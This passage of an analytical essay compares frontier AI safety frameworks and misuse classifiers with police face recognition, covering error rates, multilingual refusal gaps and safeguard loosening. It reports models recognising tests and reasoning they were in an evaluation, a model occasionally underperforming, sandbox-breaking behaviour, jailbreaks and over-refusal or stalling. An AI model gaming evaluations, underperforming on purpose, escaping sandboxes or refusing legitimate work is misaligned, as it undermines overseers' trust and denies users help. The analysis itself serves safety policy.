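Several pieces of moderate evidence can together support a strong conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. These four may not be independent, just as repeated walks by one volunteer are not. A model that can recognise when people are testing it could pass Anthropic's behavioural tests, and if earlier models could do this too, the reassuring experience with them would also be weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument and writes that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

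METR examined the argument in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

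The two findings are compatible. Anthropic's conclusion in July was probably correct, but if METR is right, that conclusion depended on the models' limited capabilities, and Anthropic will need better evidence about the models' motives and its own monitoring as they improve.

METR's criticism did not oblige Anthropic to hold anything back. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

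### The EU's acceptance criteria

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to say in advance what they would count as an acceptable risk. Signing is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of a whole society.

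For each such risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may also use other measures, such as the model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so that the signatory describes the next danger before it arrives. If tiers do not suit a risk, the signatory can use other criteria but must justify them. It must also explain how it will use the criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk.

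The company then has to leave a safety margin to allow for abilities that emerge after testing, abilities that the tests fail to bring out, and safeguards that people get around. The margin serves the same purpose as the confidence interval in an equivalence test, except that the developer has to judge how wide an "appropriate" margin is instead of calculating it.

Signatories of the Code may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, this commitment makes no exception for a close race with careless rivals, so a company cannot justify unacceptable risks by showing that another company's are worse.

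However, the Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Each developer chooses its own tiers and margin, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while both following their own criteria. Signatories also have to track more than one set of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers European and Californian requirements, states that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

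OpenAI and Anthropic have called for rules that apply to every developer. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of shared thresholds that no company could pass without adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

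## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

The closest parallel to live face scanning in frontier AI is the misuse classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Both look for rare cases among many innocent ones. The classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it intervenes. Raising the threshold reduces the number of legitimate requests refused but increases the number of dangerous ones missed.

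### Two generations of one classifier

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error in its "constitutional classifiers". Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, and train the classifier on artificial examples of what the rules allow and forbid. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

The table draws on Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and takes its figures for the 2026 version from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safeguards.

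| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed misuse | 4.4% of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks succeeded, against 86% with no classifier | Human testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Refused legitimate work | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of harmless requests |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The figures for missed misuse come from different kinds of test, so they do not show how much detection improved. The 2025 figure for refusals amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. As with the Essex results, this may not reflect a real increase. The 2026 figure comes from a month of real use.

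The newer system has two stages. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Many false flags are acceptable at the first stage because they lead only to this further check. Police similarly have human examiners review the results of a face search. But Anthropic measured the errors of both stages together, while the tests of the Police National Database did not measure the combined errors of the search and the examiners.

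### Equal error rates, unequal reliability

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate requests. Two populations of users each send a million requests. Misuse makes up one request in 10,000 in population A and one in a million in population B:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse requests | 100 | 1 |
| Correct flags (expected) | 95 | 0.95 |
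| False flags | 500 | 500 |
| PPV | 16% | 0.2% |

In both populations, each request from a legitimate user has a one in 2,000 chance of being falsely flagged. But about one flag in six is correct in population A, compared with one in 530 in population B. As in the watchlist example, making flags equally reliable at the same detection rate would make false flag rates unequal, here by a factor of about 100.

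The PPV affects what a developer can reasonably do with a flag. If every request came from a different person and the developer banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about five legitimate users for each misuser in population A and more than 500 in population B.

Anthropic's Fable models handle flagged requests more mildly. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, an older model answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A false flag then gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Limits on what police may do after a face recognition alert similarly reduce the harm of false alerts.

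### Weaker safeguards in some languages

An average detection rate can hide large differences between users. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured how often models refused harmful requests without the help of a separate classifier. The average refusal rate was 87.9% in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little.

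The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests in most of the 23 languages, so the information needed to refuse was usually there. If the signal is merely weaker in some languages, a separate threshold for each language might restore much of the protection. Software can identify a request's language far more reliably than it can identify a person's race from a photograph.

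Some older models have even wider gaps. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four small models with 100 prompts in each language. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of the English prompts and 7% of the Somali ones. The smallest gap was 40 percentage points, for Gemma-2-9B.

Other results are more encouraging. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests across nine arrangements of languages. However, its main comparisons used translations into Spanish and Chinese, so they provide little evidence about a language like Somali. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection was weakest against jailbreaks.

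The most dangerous requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon, put people at risk whatever language they speak. A malicious user can write in the language where detection is weakest, much as an impostor can choose which passport to steal, so detection in that language limits everyone's protection. For these requests, a developer should set a minimum detection rate for every language, which matters more than making the rates equal.

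False flags fall on the users themselves, so equality matters more for these errors. A test also has to count every way a model can withhold help. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models' requests for clarification were concentrated among prompts that stated the user's identity. The study treats this stalling as equivalent to a refusal because the user still doesn't get the answer.

Classifiers can also treat people unequally when the text is about them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services flagged too much harmless speech about some groups, including Muslims and Jews, and missed too much abuse of disabled, Asian and Latino people. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise reports that overall averages hide differences in how well groups are protected.

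The choice of test sentences can exaggerate these gaps. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people as hate speech, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Controlling for wording reduced the excess for Black people to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Differences between groups in missed hate speech mostly remained.

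Developers can compare false flags across groups much more easily than police can compare false alerts, because a popular service quickly handles enough requests. Testing for a twofold difference takes about 36 false flags per group, or 72,000 harmless requests per group if 0.05% of them are flagged. Someone still has to check which flagged requests were harmless. The system doesn't flag the misuse it misses, so to measure that the developer has to send its own test requests, just as Essex Police send volunteers past their cameras.

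### A separate threshold for vetted users

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. The same request can therefore succeed for a vetted laboratory and fail for a member of the public, as if the two groups had different thresholds.

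Suppose population B in the invented example consists of vetted organisations. Switching off the classifier for them would let through 500 more legitimate requests and about one more case of misuse in every million requests. That is worthwhile if a missed case of misuse does less than about 530 times as much harm as a refused legitimate request. For population A, switching it off would be worthwhile only if a miss did less than about five times as much harm.

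A miss that helped someone build a weapon could do millions of times as much harm as a refusal. To justify looser safeguards for such requests, a developer needs ways to deter misuse and catch it afterwards, as well as a lower rate of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

Vetting is easier to defend than a different match threshold for each race, because an organisation can apply for access and show what work it does, but people can't change their race. Vetting can still exclude legitimate users, such as an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch in September 2026, while the company worked with the US government to admit others. A biologist in Nairobi could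 therefore be refused help that a Boston laboratory received, even if both were equally trustworthy. A developer could check for this by publishing approval rates and waiting times by country and type of organisation.

### Ranking the errors

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it explicitly treated misses as worse than false flags. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology requests, and accepted many false flags, because a miss could be catastrophic. The classifier had a deliberate safety margin, so it also blocked requests that resembled dangerous ones but were very likely harmless. At launch, Anthropic reported that the new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects.

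A ranking still needs a limit, because a classifier that blocked every biology question would have no misses. A developer could commit to a maximum miss rate for each type of misuse and then reduce false flags as far as that limit allows. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no such limit.

### When a test finds no danger

Failing to find a dangerous ability in a model does not always rule it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats this uncertainty differently at two capability thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic was not fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed this threshold, so it acted as if the model had, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

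The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. The company had treated doubt as a reason to assume danger at CB-1 but did not do so here. This difference mattered less in practice because Anthropic still restricted access to the model's research biology abilities.

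One exercise shows how weak the evidence can be. Five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the specialist submissions from the generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

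Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise that the model had largely closed the expertise gap in that scenario. This counts somewhat against the CB-2 finding, which Anthropic based on other weaknesses, including poor strategic judgment and errors that only experts would catch. But five teams are too few to establish whether the model can replace specialists.

In a separate test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but they do not rule out the danger. A framework should specify what the developer must do after an inconclusive result.

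The same problem arose with the next release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but asked what higher score would have counted as crossing it. He disputed Anthropic's finding on automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. If this measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in pace, the best estimate is just below the threshold but the upper end of the range is far above it, so an equivalence test would not show that the model is below the threshold.

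### Loosening safeguards after complaints

British police chiefs lowered their match threshold after forces complained about lost leads. Anthropic's customers also complained, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the September changes addressed a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

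Anthropic had better grounds for its change than the police did. It had announced at launch that it would reduce false flags, and it retrained its biology classifier with advice from outside experts. In August, Anthropic reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. In September, it cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 then blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early tests. If these reductions compound, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did at launch, and about a tenth as many biology requests.

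A classifier may block less because it is more accurate, because the developer defines danger more narrowly, or because the developer tolerates more misses. Part of the September reduction came from a narrower definition, because Anthropic began letting Fable users search for software vulnerabilities.

To know whether protection had weakened, outsiders would need the miss rate before and after each change, measured on the same test. In August, Anthropic confirmed that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous biology, but gave no rate in its announcement. In September, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier scored perfectly on a test of harmful examples, but a test that easy may not detect a small loss of protection. If Anthropic had published a maximum miss rate before launch, it would have been harder for commercial pressure to influence how much loss of protection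 the company accepted.

### Testing by outsiders

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also paid outside testers. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to defeat Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and did not get a complete working attack from that model alone.

Testing by a public body can find problems that a company's own programme does not. Before Fable 5's release, more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many requests). However, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

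Other independent testers had trouble evaluating the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards blocked some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld confidential test questions because Anthropic would store them. A release condition could require developers to give approved testers full access under suitable confidentiality rules.

A government can also force a developer to suspend a model. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Export controls are a blunt way to do this. A written condition could specify in advance which failures lead to a suspension and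 what evidence would end it.

### Where the comparison fails

Most conditions in frontier safety frameworks concern the absolute risk of a model causing a catastrophe. A limit on differences between groups would not rule out that risk, because a model that endangered everyone equally would satisfy it. Maximum risk levels and minimum safeguards therefore carry over from face recognition more readily. Limits on group differences are still useful for judging how a classifier treats its users.

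Catastrophes also can't be counted in a trial. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the annual chance of one is below one in 1,000. Developers have to use substitutes, such as expert ratings and laboratory tasks, and argue about how well these predict real harm. Anthropic plans to retire one biology test because it increasingly doubts that high-scoring designs would work in practice.

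Deliberate attackers make even the available counts hard to interpret. Passers-by do not keep changing their faces to make a camera misidentify them, but people attacking an AI model learn from refusals and can share a method that works. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts therefore does not mean that each attacker has a one in 198,000 chance of success. The count also depends on which queries are included. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts only queries from users whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time.

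Finally, a language model may act differently if something in its instructions suggests a test, whereas a face-matching algorithm gives two photographs the same score whether NIST or a police force runs it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes justified its actions by reasoning that it was in a simulation or evaluation, and that Mythos 5.1 did so less often. In the biology tests of Mythos 5.1, even a version trained without safeguards occasionally refused tasks or performed below its ability. Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions, but a larger one could make a dangerous model seem safe. A developer cannot fix this by repeating the test, because every run could have the same bias.

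### The case for flexible commitments

These differences give developers a reason to avoid rigid rules. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Programmers who never ask about biology would have had to wait too. Releasing the model with a very broad classifier gave them access while limiting the danger.

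A fixed rule can also become too weak. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but by June 2026 it was no longer certain that this was enough. A rule that fixed this narrow list a year earlier would have let the company release a more capable model with outdated protection. A developer may also need to change its classifier within hours when someone finds a new jailbreak. Requiring a regulator's prior approval for every change, as the draft clause for live scanning does, could therefore leave the public exposed.

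A deployment condition can treat tightening a safeguard differently from loosening it. The developer could tighten a misuse classifier immediately and publish its reasons afterwards. Before loosening one, it would have to publish the expected effect on misses, measured by a tester it does not control. This rule would not work for a face recognition match threshold, because tightening it can leave some groups with far more misses. An overly strict misuse classifier also does harm, particularly to researchers, but many users can still get help from an older model while the developer corrects it. Under this rule, Anthropic could have launched Fable 5 in June with its very broad safeguards, but would have needed independent evidence before narrowing them in August.
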